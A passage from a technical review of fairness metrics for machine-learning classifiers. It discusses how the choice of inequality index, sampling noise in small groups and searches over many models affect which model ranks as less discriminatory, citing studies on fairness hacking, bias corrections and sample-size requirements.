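| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Mean benefits of the three groups | 1, 1 and 0 | 1.15, 0.85 and 1 |
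| Largest gap | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Between-group component at α = 2 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| The same index with each group counted once | 0.250 | 0.008 |

One reason to accept the between-group component's ranking is that model W affects far more people. Someone who sees discrimination law as a protection for minorities will reject that ranking, because it gives a minority's complete exclusion less weight the smaller the minority is. A lower α reduces the disagreement. At α = 0.5, the component is 0.020 for model V and 0.011 for model W, so V is worse even with groups weighted by size. But the same α also makes each false negative count as much as about six false positives, and a developer might not want both effects.

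### When all the indices must agree

Economists can often tell whether the choice of index matters before they calculate one. They order people from the lowest benefit to the highest and plot the share of the total benefit held by the worst-off 10%, then the worst-off 20%, and so on, which gives a Lorenz curve. The curve is a straight diagonal if everyone has the same benefit, and it falls further below that line as inequality increases. The table gives points on the curves for the strict model and for the lenient model with 30 false positives.

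| Worst-off share of people | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their share of all benefit, lenient model | 7.7% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| Their share of all benefit, strict model | 0% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

The curves cross at about a third of the population. The lenient model gives more to those at the very bottom, and the strict model spreads benefits more evenly above them.

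In 1970, Atkinson compared distributions with the same mean, using welfare functions that add up people's utilities and give less weight to each extra unit of benefit a person receives. He showed that if one Lorenz curve is never below the other, every such function ranks its distribution at least as high. If the curves cross, some of these functions rank one distribution higher and some the other. Later economists extended the result to distributions with different means. When the curves don't cross, every index that satisfies anonymity, population invariance, scale invariance and the transfer principle gives the same ranking. When they do cross, a defender of either model can find an index with these properties that favours it.

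When each model makes only one kind of error, their curves usually cross. If a share f of people are false positives under one model and a share g are false negatives under the other, the curves cross unless f is at least 1 − 2g. For example, if the strict model wrongly refuses 10% of people, the curves cross whenever the lenient model wrongly accepts fewer than 80%. When the curves cross, a low enough α always favours the lenient model, because a false negative leaves someone with no benefit, while a high enough α always favours the strict one. Above 80%, every standard index ranks the lenient model as fairer, though few people would agree.

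A developer can avoid crossing curves by comparing models that accept the same number of people from the same pool. The model with more errors then has more people at 0 and more at 2, and its curve is lower everywhere between the endpoints. Adding a constant to every benefit can't reverse the order either, because the means stay equal. The drawback is that the overall index then only counts errors, as its closed form showed.

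When there are three or more groups, the choice of index can change which model has the larger between-group component, even if the models have the same overall mean benefit and the same largest gap between groups. Suppose three equally large groups have mean benefits of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1 under one model, and 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2 under another. The first model leaves one group behind and the second favours one group. Both have an overall mean of 1 and a largest gap of 0.3, and they tie on the Gini index and on generalized entropy at α = 2. The first model has the higher between-group component at α = 1 (0.0104 against 0.0097), and the second has the higher one at α = 3 (0.0103 against 0.0097). People who think discrimination is mainly about groups being left behind therefore have a reason to choose an α below 2.

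### How often it matters in practice

Rankings can reverse, as these examples show, but real models might rarely be so evenly matched. Early studies suggested that the choice of measure often makes little difference. *Fairness Hacking* cites a 2018 comparison by Friedler and colleagues in which different fairness measures correlated strongly. Majumder and colleagues later reported in *Fair Enough* that 26 metrics for classifiers fell into seven clusters, and that the metrics in each cluster largely measured the same thing.

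Some measures always agree because they are functions of the same quantity. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) applies the PQ index, which compares two ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers, to groups. The version it uses equals 1 − 1 / √(1 + 2 GE(2)), where GE(2) is the generalized entropy index at α = 2 with every group counted once. Jain's fairness index, which Mendez and Kampik describe as common in computer networking, equals 1 / (1 + 2 GE(2)). Although the PQ index, Jain's index and GE(2) come from different fields, they always rank models the same way, so their agreement is no evidence that a ranking is robust.

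Sheng and colleagues compared their index with the largest gap between groups, using models produced by several fairness methods. They calculated the index for each possible outcome and kept the highest value, so they didn't have to choose between counting acceptances and counting refusals. On the Adult data, with two groups, and on another income dataset with five, the two measures mostly showed the same trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The same method came out best on both. There were exceptions, including one method whose curve for error rates on Adult looked different under the two measures.

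The agreement on the Adult dataset is less informative than it seems. With two groups, any scale-invariant index that weights both groups equally depends only on the ratio of their rates, so the experiment is another instance of the familiar comparison between a ratio and a difference.

The largest gap between groups and the PQ index gave different results when Sheng and colleagues divided people into many groups. When they added groups to simulated data with rates between two fixed extremes, the largest gap stayed the same while the PQ index fell. Two groups with selection rates of 40% and 60% have a PQ index of 0.019, but ten groups spread evenly over the same range have an index of only 0.008. Fairness methods also looked unreliable by the largest gap but effective by the PQ index, apparently because they balanced most groups and failed a few. Sheng and colleagues consider the index's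 stability an advantage. It does protect against a chance result in a tiny group, but it would also hide a real failure there, and they warn that optimizing for their measure could underrepresent small or marginalized groups.

The broadest use of inequality indices for ranking models comes from medicine. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) used results for 576 patients to rank 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours on scans, once by performance and once by equity. The equity ranking was based on seven inequality indices, including the Gini, Atkinson, Theil and generalized entropy indices, applied to 28 measures of how well each model did for each patient. The two rankings were then combined using five sets of weights, from 90% performance and 10% equity to the reverse. The same four models came top under all five.

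This is reassuring for a hospital that wants to pick one of those four, but it reveals little about how the choice of index affects the ranking. Changing the weights changed the balance between performance and equity, but the equity ranking always combined all seven indices. The seven also overlap, since the Theil and Atkinson indices and the coefficient of variation each rank models the same way as some version of generalized entropy.

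The link between performance and equity is also partly arithmetic. For a quality score between 0 and 1, generalized entropy at α = 2 cannot exceed 0.056 if the average is 0.9, but it can reach 0.33 if the average is 0.6, so better models have less room for inequality. The effect reverses when the index is computed on errors. Some of the 28 measures are distances between the model's outline and the correct one, where lower is better, and a model with tiny errors for most patients and larger ones for a few can look very unequal. For example, two groups with accuracies of 90% and 99% are more equal in accuracy than two groups with 60% and 70% (0.001 against 0.003). They are less equal in error rates (0.33 against 0.010), because their error rates are 10% and 1%, while those of the other pair are 40% and 30%.

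Ruffle and colleagues' equity ranking also compares individual patients rather than groups. Differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in results, depending on the measure, while differences between models explained 4% to 22%. Much of the inequality therefore probably reflects how hard each tumour is to outline, and a model could rank well on equity and still do worse for women. In separate comparisons of patient groups, some models had much larger gaps than others.

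Research on recommender systems offers the most direct tests because it compares whole rankings of models. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) used Kendall's tau to compare rankings and found that even measures based on different concepts of fairness can order models similarly. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) treats two measures as equivalent if their tau is at least 0.9. With 18 models, two equivalent measures could order about 8 of the 153 pairs differently. The paper's new measure was far from equivalent to most existing ones, with tau between −1 and 0.24. Only the standard deviation consistently agreed with it, with a tau of at least 0.62.

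The same results show that the Gini index and the standard deviation can give nearly opposite rankings of which recommenders treat users most equally. The Gini index ranked recommenders in much the same order as their effectiveness did, with a tau between 0.43 and 1. The standard deviation ranked them in roughly the opposite order, with a tau between −1 and −0.52. This is probably because the Gini index divides by the average, so for the same spread, a higher average lowers the Gini index but not the standard deviation.

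High correlations would not fully reassure a developer, because researchers usually calculate them across models of very different quality, where a bad model tends to score badly on every measure. The models a company seriously considers are often almost equally accurate, and a correlation over all models is weak evidence of how the best few would be ordered.

### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

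In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff tested how much freedom an unscrupulous analyst would have in choosing a fairness measure. They trained a model to predict how much patients use health care and checked it with twelve measures. For race, four measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. For widowed people, two measures indicated bias in one direction and the other ten in the opposite direction.

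A majority vote among the twelve measures would not resolve this disagreement. A group that tends to get lower scores will often have more false negatives and fewer false positives at the same cut-off, so measures based on these two errors can give opposite results for the same reason. The eight-to-four split depends on how many measures of each kind the software happens to include.

Some measures can fail to detect even an extreme disparity. Meding and Hagendorff simulated two groups whose accuracies differed by 70 percentage points. Most measures detected a significant bias, but the gap in selection rates and two others did not. A company with such a model could truthfully report one of those three and appear unbiased.

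An analyst can also keep the same measure and search through attributes for one that gives the desired result. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model designed to have no bias, and some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. They found that this search also works with the Theil index. It may tempt both a company that wants to find no discrimination and a critic who wants to find some.

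Inequality indices add more settings that an analyst could search through for a favourable score. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a defence called multiverse analysis, in which the analyst lists every defensible choice, calculates the scores for every combination and publishes them all. In the paper's case study on health insurance coverage, the same model got very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated. The small example below applies the method to the lenient model, which has 15 false positives, and the strict model, which has 10 false negatives.

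| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default benefits | Lenient (0.041 against 0.105) | Lenient (0.048 against 0.056) | Strict (0.039 against 0.058) |
| Default benefits plus 1 | Lenient (0.0125 against 0.0148) | Strict (0.0125 against 0.0138) | Strict (0.0107 against 0.0153) |

Each model wins three of the six comparisons. A developer who published only one cell could make either model the winner, but readers of the full table would see that the ranking depends on the settings. An analyst using this method can still leave inconvenient choices off the list, and a count of wins would again depend on which variants the analyst included.

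Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers register their choice of measure and protected attributes before they analyse the data, as medical researchers register trials. They also want researchers to give a reason for each choice, ideally based on a theory of justice. They are wary of publishing every available measure, because some rest on incompatible ideas of fairness, and they ask researchers who do so to explain why they set some results aside. Registration works better for outside auditors than for developers, who can train and test many models in private before registering anything.

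### What a decisive study would need

None of these studies measured how often a defensible change of α, benefits or group weights would change which model a developer chooses. A researcher could find out by collecting the models that companies considered for a decision, keeping those accurate enough to use, and recalculating the ranking under each setting. The main result would be how often the top-ranked model changes, along with how often the Lorenz curves of the leading models cross. Ruffle and colleagues already have seven indices for 18 models, so comparing the seven separate rankings would be an easy first step.

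If the winner often changes with the settings, someone has to decide which settings are right. Expressing the settings as an exchange rate between errors makes it easier to ask people who are not statisticians. Researchers could ask defendants, victims of crime and judges how many wrongful releases are as bad as one wrongful detention. If most answers fell between two and six, α would run from about 1.2 down to about 0.5, and a model that came first throughout that range would be a safe choice for a court. If the winner changed within the range, more data about the models could not settle the choice, because the people who answered would disagree about how much worse a wrongful detention is.

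## Whether scores from limited data can rank models

Even analysts who agree on the index, the benefit values and the groups can rank two models wrongly, because they calculate every score from a limited number of people. This makes the scores imprecise and most summary measures too high on average, by an amount that differs between models.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in two groups, and an auditor tests it on 50 people from each. It might get 38 right in one group and 42 in the other, a gap of 0.08. Although the true gap is zero, repeated samples of this size would show an average gap of about 0.06, because a chance difference in either direction counts as a positive gap.

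### How noise adds to the spread between groups

Lum and colleagues calculate this excess exactly for one summary measure, the variance. There are K groups, and group k has true accuracy μₖ and sample accuracy Yₖ. The sampling variance σₖ² measures how much Yₖ would vary from one sample to the next. The derivation assumes that the groups' samples are independent and has four steps.

1. The average of a squared quantity is its average squared plus its variance. Yₖ² is therefore μₖ² + σₖ² on average.
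2. The mean of the observed accuracies, Ȳ, varies less because some of the groups' errors cancel. If μ̄ is the mean of the true accuracies, Ȳ² is μ̄² + Σσₖ² / K² on average.
3. The observed variance is (ΣYₖ² − KȲ²) / (K − 1). Substituting the two averages gives [Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² + Σσₖ² − Σσₖ² / K] / (K − 1).
4. The first term, divided by K − 1, is the true variance. The other two add up to Σσₖ² × (K − 1) / K, which becomes the average of the σₖ² after the same division.

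The result is

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose 100 groups have 50 members each, and the model's true accuracy is 0.8 in all of them. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The true variance between groups is 0, but the observed variance will be about 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically appear about 28 points apart.

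The formula also provides a correction. An analyst can estimate each group's sampling variance as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ, where nₖ is the number of people tested in the group, and subtract the average of these estimates from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for combining the results of different experiments. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing a negative result with zero.

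Without the correction, noise can determine the ranking. Suppose one model is 90% accurate in every group and another is 60% accurate. With 100 groups of 50 people, the observed variance will be about 0.0018 for the first and 0.0048 for the second, so the less accurate model looks more discriminatory although neither treats any group differently. For selection rates, the uncorrected variance makes models that select very few people look less discriminatory. It will be about 0.001 for a model that selects 5% of every group, compared with about 0.005 for one that selects 50%.

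The between-group component of the generalized entropy index has the same problem. If an analyst divides n people into K groups at random, the between-group component at α = 2 is on average (K − 1) / (n − 1) of the overall index. For ten people in three groups, this is 22%. The classifier C1 had a between-group component of 0.025 and an overall index of 0.200, a share of 12.5%, so its groups differed less than random groups would on average. The share expected by chance is much smaller in larger samples, and would be about 2% if an analyst divided a COMPAS test set of about 1,700 defendants into 40 groups.

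Lum and colleagues could not find such a simple formula for every summary measure, so they also ran a simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a chosen minimum and 90%. They applied six measures to the groups' accuracies: the max-min difference, the max-min ratio, the maximum absolute deviation, the mean absolute deviation, the variance, and the generalized entropy index. Over 1,000 runs for each setting, all six were higher on average than the true disparity, even when every group had the same true accuracy.

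The excess grew with the number of groups, because each group then had fewer people. A developer who tests a spam filter by the writer's age and language could wrongly conclude that language matters more, because there are more languages than age bands.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

A corrected score is still an estimate, so an analyst also needs an interval that shows how uncertain it is. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws samples, with replacement, from the people already tested, calculates the score for each sample, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the scores. If the method works, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

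Lum and colleagues tested it with 5,000 people in 100 groups. Group sizes were either all 50 or ranged from 10 to 90, and the groups' true accuracies were either all 80% or ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows how many of 1,000 intervals contained the true variance.

| True accuracies | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
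| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, every uncorrected interval falsely indicated a disparity. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not help, because the bootstrap adds a second round of noise. The original sample varies around the true accuracies, and the bootstrap samples vary around the original sample. For a group of n people with true accuracy μ, the total sampling variance is 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n². With 50 people and an accuracy of 0.8, this is 0.0063, almost twice the original 0.0032, so a single correction removes only about half. Lum and colleagues' double correction subtracts the full variance.

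The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data, and it was 87.3% accurate on the test set of about 14,650 people. The smallest of the five racial groups made up 0.9% of the test set, and the smallest of the eight age groups 0.1%, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may still treat some groups worse, but the data are too limited to rule out equal treatment.

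### When groups are very small

Some groups are so small that even their basic rates are unreliable. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) count only 56 possible confusion matrices for a test of five people, compared with 176,851 for a test of 100. One decision can therefore change a small group's rate substantially. A rate can also be undefined. In a group of five people with a base rate of 25%, there is a 24% chance that nobody has true label 1, and then the group has no false negative rate.

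Briscoe and colleagues propose judging a small group's score by how often a sample of the same size from a reference group would score as low or lower. For example, if the reference group's accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 people scores 80%, about 90% of such samples would score 80% or lower, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Briscoe and colleagues propose smoothing a small group's results by adding imaginary people with the same mix of outcomes as everyone outside the group. Suppose a model is right about 4 of 10 people in a group and 80% of everyone else. Adding ten imaginary people, eight of them classified correctly, raises the group's accuracy from 40% to 60%. They tested this by drawing small samples from ten racial groups in the COMPAS data and an income dataset. For all 15 metrics, smoothing brought a sample's scores closer on average to the scores for the full group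 the sample came from.

Smoothing does this by assuming that the group resembles everyone else, which is the point in dispute. In the example, it reduces the gap from 40 points to 20 even if the true gap is 40. For accuracy and selection rates, adding λ imaginary people to a group of n multiplies the group's gap by n / (n + λ) for every model, so smoothing cannot change which of two models has the larger gap for that group. It can reverse a ranking based on several groups, because it shrinks the gaps of small groups most.

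A different response is to test whether a gap could be due to chance. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate a 95% interval for the difference between a group's selection rate and that of everyone outside it, and report a violation if the interval excludes zero. They use a standard formula if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 refused both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use Bayesian inference, initially treating all possible rates as equally likely and then updating with the data.

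The same method shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model refuses 30% of the population, it must refuse at least 6 members of a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses half the population, it must refuse 9 of the ten. If it refuses 90%, no group with fewer than 35 members can show a significant disadvantage, even if the model refuses all of them.

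Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap, using 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, but the test never found a violation. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed within the limit but was statistically significant. The test's consistency in the small group is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a test with too little data will almost always find no violation. The test also cannot rank two models that both fail, because it gives only a yes-or-no result.

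*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these tests into a score for ranking models. A group's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For example, a gap of 0.20 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 has an excess of 0.05. A model's score is the average excess over all groups.

This prevents noise in tiny groups from dominating the score, but it can also hide large disparities. Suppose a population has two groups of 10,000 people and one group of 20. Model X selects half of each large group but only 6 of the 20 people in the small one, a gap of 0.20. Model Y's selection rates for the two large groups differ by 0.05, and it treats the small group like everyone else. Model X scores zero because the interval for the small group just includes zero, while model Y scores about 0.024 and so ranks as more discriminatory.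 If the small group had 80 members and model X selected 24 of them, the gap would still be 0.20, but the excess would be about 0.10 and model X would rank as worse. The score therefore depends on how many people an auditor tests as well as on how the model treats them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that a score of zero does not rule out a real disparity in a small group.

Its experiments also show that trying to remove disparities that may only be noise can make a model's predictions worse. In the German Credit data, almost none of the gaps in true positive rates were statistically significant. A training method that penalized only gaps above a significance threshold kept its prediction loss at about 0.53. When the researchers removed the threshold and strengthened the penalty, the loss rose to about 0.69, the same as for a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%.

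### Choosing the best of many models

Noise causes a further problem when a developer searches many models for the one with the least disparity. Such searches are possible because many models can perform equally well but make different predictions, which is called model multiplicity. A model that classifies eight of ten people correctly can make its two mistakes in 45 different ways, and some of these are worse for one group than others.

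Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists. They want the law to require companies in housing, employment and credit to make a reasonable search for one before using a model that disadvantages a group. Companies are better placed to search than the people who sue them, because they have the data and already compare many versions of a model for accuracy. Black and colleagues cite an independent review of Upstart, an online lender, as evidence that such searches can succeed. The review found models with less disparity that performed about as well as the original.

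However, a model may have the lowest measured disparity only by chance. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 0.10, tests them on the same 500 people from each of two groups, and finds that any two of them give different predictions for about 10% of people. The lowest of the 100 measured gaps will typically be about 0.035 below the average, so the search appears to have reduced the gap by a third. The apparent improvement will vanish when the developer applies the chosen model to new people.

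Laufer and Raghavan, with Solon Barocas, tested whether such improvements last. They split each dataset into one part for training models, a second for choosing between them and a third for a final test. For each method they trained 10,000 models, changing either the random seed or the sample of training data each time. They then drew 100 of these models at random, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second part of the data, and measured its gap on the third. They repeated the draw 2,000 times.

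The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 models. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the repetitions. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap of the 100 in the final test.

| Data | Model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | Still the best |
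|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | Random seed | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest | Training sample | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Training sample | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.4 | −0.006 | 1.8% |
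| German Credit | Random forest | Random seed | +0.2 | −0.003 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Training sample | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1.3% |

On Adult, every search reduced the gap for new people, and the searches with random forests also raised utility. On German Credit, the search found the best of the 100 models little more often than the 1% expected from picking at random. Laufer and Raghavan attribute this to the much smaller dataset (1,000 applicants) and to the small disparity of the original models.

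The asterisks probably overstate the certainty of the results on Adult. The repetitions used different models but the same test sample, so they do not show how much the results would change with a different one.

Even on the Adult dataset, the search often rejected a model that turned out to have a smaller gap than the one it chose. Some scholars have suggested penalizing companies that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and Raghavan point out that this would punish companies for searching in good faith.

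A court faces a harder version of the problem because it has no unused data on which to test an alternative. Laufer and Raghavan show that if no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. The rule selects everyone with true label 1 in the company's development data and everyone in the data collected since, but it is no use for evaluating new applicants.

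### When to stop searching

A company could keep training models indefinitely in search of a better one. Under the stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, it can stop once it shows that the expected reduction in disparity from one more model no longer justifies the cost of training it.

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Disparity cannot fall below zero, so the improvement is at most the current lowest disparity. After t models, the chance of beating the best is at most

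1 − [(t − 1) / δ + 1]^(−1 / (t − 1))

where δ is the risk of error that the company accepts. At δ = 0.05, this limit is 7.4% after 100 models. The limit is cautious because it must hold however long the company continues, and whenever it decides to stop. If the lowest gap so far is 5 percentage points and the company would train another model only for an expected reduction of at least 0.1 points, it can stop after about 450 models.

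The researchers tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three types of model. They drew 3,000 people from each dataset, trained 5,000 models of each type on parts of that sample, and used the full dataset to calculate each model's true disparity. They repeated this 45 times. The highest and lowest disparities often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The researchers measured these differences on the full datasets, so small test samples did not cause them.

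Most of the reduction in disparity came early. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced it by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The rule generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and even longer with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so a company could hardly cite expense as a reason not to search on this scale. Lenders usually have far more data, which makes training more expensive but probably also makes the models more alike.

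The guarantee covers only the value of searching further. It assumes that, as the search continues, the best model's measured disparity falls on average by at least as much as its true disparity. (The paper's formula for this assumption reverses the inequality, but its explanation and the guarantee both require the direction given here.) The guarantee does not show that the chosen model's true disparity is as low as its measured one. To estimate the true disparity, the company needs to test the chosen model on people whose results were not used to choose it.

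### Ranking training methods

Variation between training runs matters most to researchers who want to know which training method discriminates less. A developer comparing two finished models only has to allow for the limited number of people in the test, while these researchers also have to allow for random differences between runs. Laufer and Raghavan cite work by Cooper and colleagues, who found that this kind of variation can change how individuals are treated, depending on which model a company happens to use.

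Suppose two methods produce average gaps of 0.08 and 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. If a researcher trains one model with each method, the worse method will show the smaller gap about 32% of the time. If the researcher averages ten runs of each, this falls to about 7%, and with 20 runs to about 2%. A published comparison based on a single run of each method is therefore weak evidence, however many people the researcher tested.

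### How many people a ranking needs

Analysts can address these problems by correcting the scores, reporting intervals and testing the chosen model on new people. These solutions work if the groups are large enough, and the size needed depends on how large the differences between models must be to matter.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two error rates, e₁ and e₂:

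N = ½ × [2.93 / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²

The constant 2.93 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If one group's error rate is 20%, the formula gives these results.

| Other group's error rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% | 90 |
| 30% | 320 |
| 25% | 1,200 |
| 22% | 7,100 |
| 21% | 27,900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Briscoe and colleagues found that the distortion from small samples becomes negligible at about 100 people, but the table shows that a sample of that size can reliably detect only very large gaps. An error rate is calculated only from people with the relevant true label. For the false negative rate, these are the people whose true label is positive, so if the base rate is 25%, a group needs about 4,800 members to provide 1,200 of them.

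Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose ranking models by N, with a higher N meaning less bias. This does not solve the problem of limited data, because they calculate N from the measured error rates as if these were exact. One face recognition system in their ranking correctly recognized 93.44% of Black women and 93.78% of Black men. Their formula gives an N of 88,612, the number of people of each sex a study would need to detect a difference that small. The published rates are consistent with 900 tests per group, in which case the gap comes from three tests.

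Showing that one model has a larger gap than another is also a different task from detecting a gap in a single model. It is easier if both models are tested on the same people, because anyone who gets the same decision from both drops out of the comparison. Suppose two models each select about half of two groups, and an auditor tests them on 1,000 people per group. With different people for each model, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about 0.032. With the same people, and models that disagree about only 5% of them, it is about 0.010. A difference of 0.03 is about one standard error in the first case and three in the second, so it would be clear only in the second.

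To have the same 90% chance of detecting a difference d between the two models' gaps, an auditor needs about 2q × (2.93 / d)² people in each group, where q is the share of people the models disagree about. Detecting a difference of two percentage points requires about 2,100 people in each group when the models disagree about 5% of people, and about 8,600 when they disagree about 20%.

A large bank could meet these requirements for men and women, and perhaps for its largest racial groups, but rarely for combinations of race, sex and age. With 200 people in each group and models that disagree on 5% of them, an auditor can reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 percentage points or more. For smaller differences, the bank can collect several years of applications before comparing the models, or treat the models as tied and choose on other grounds.
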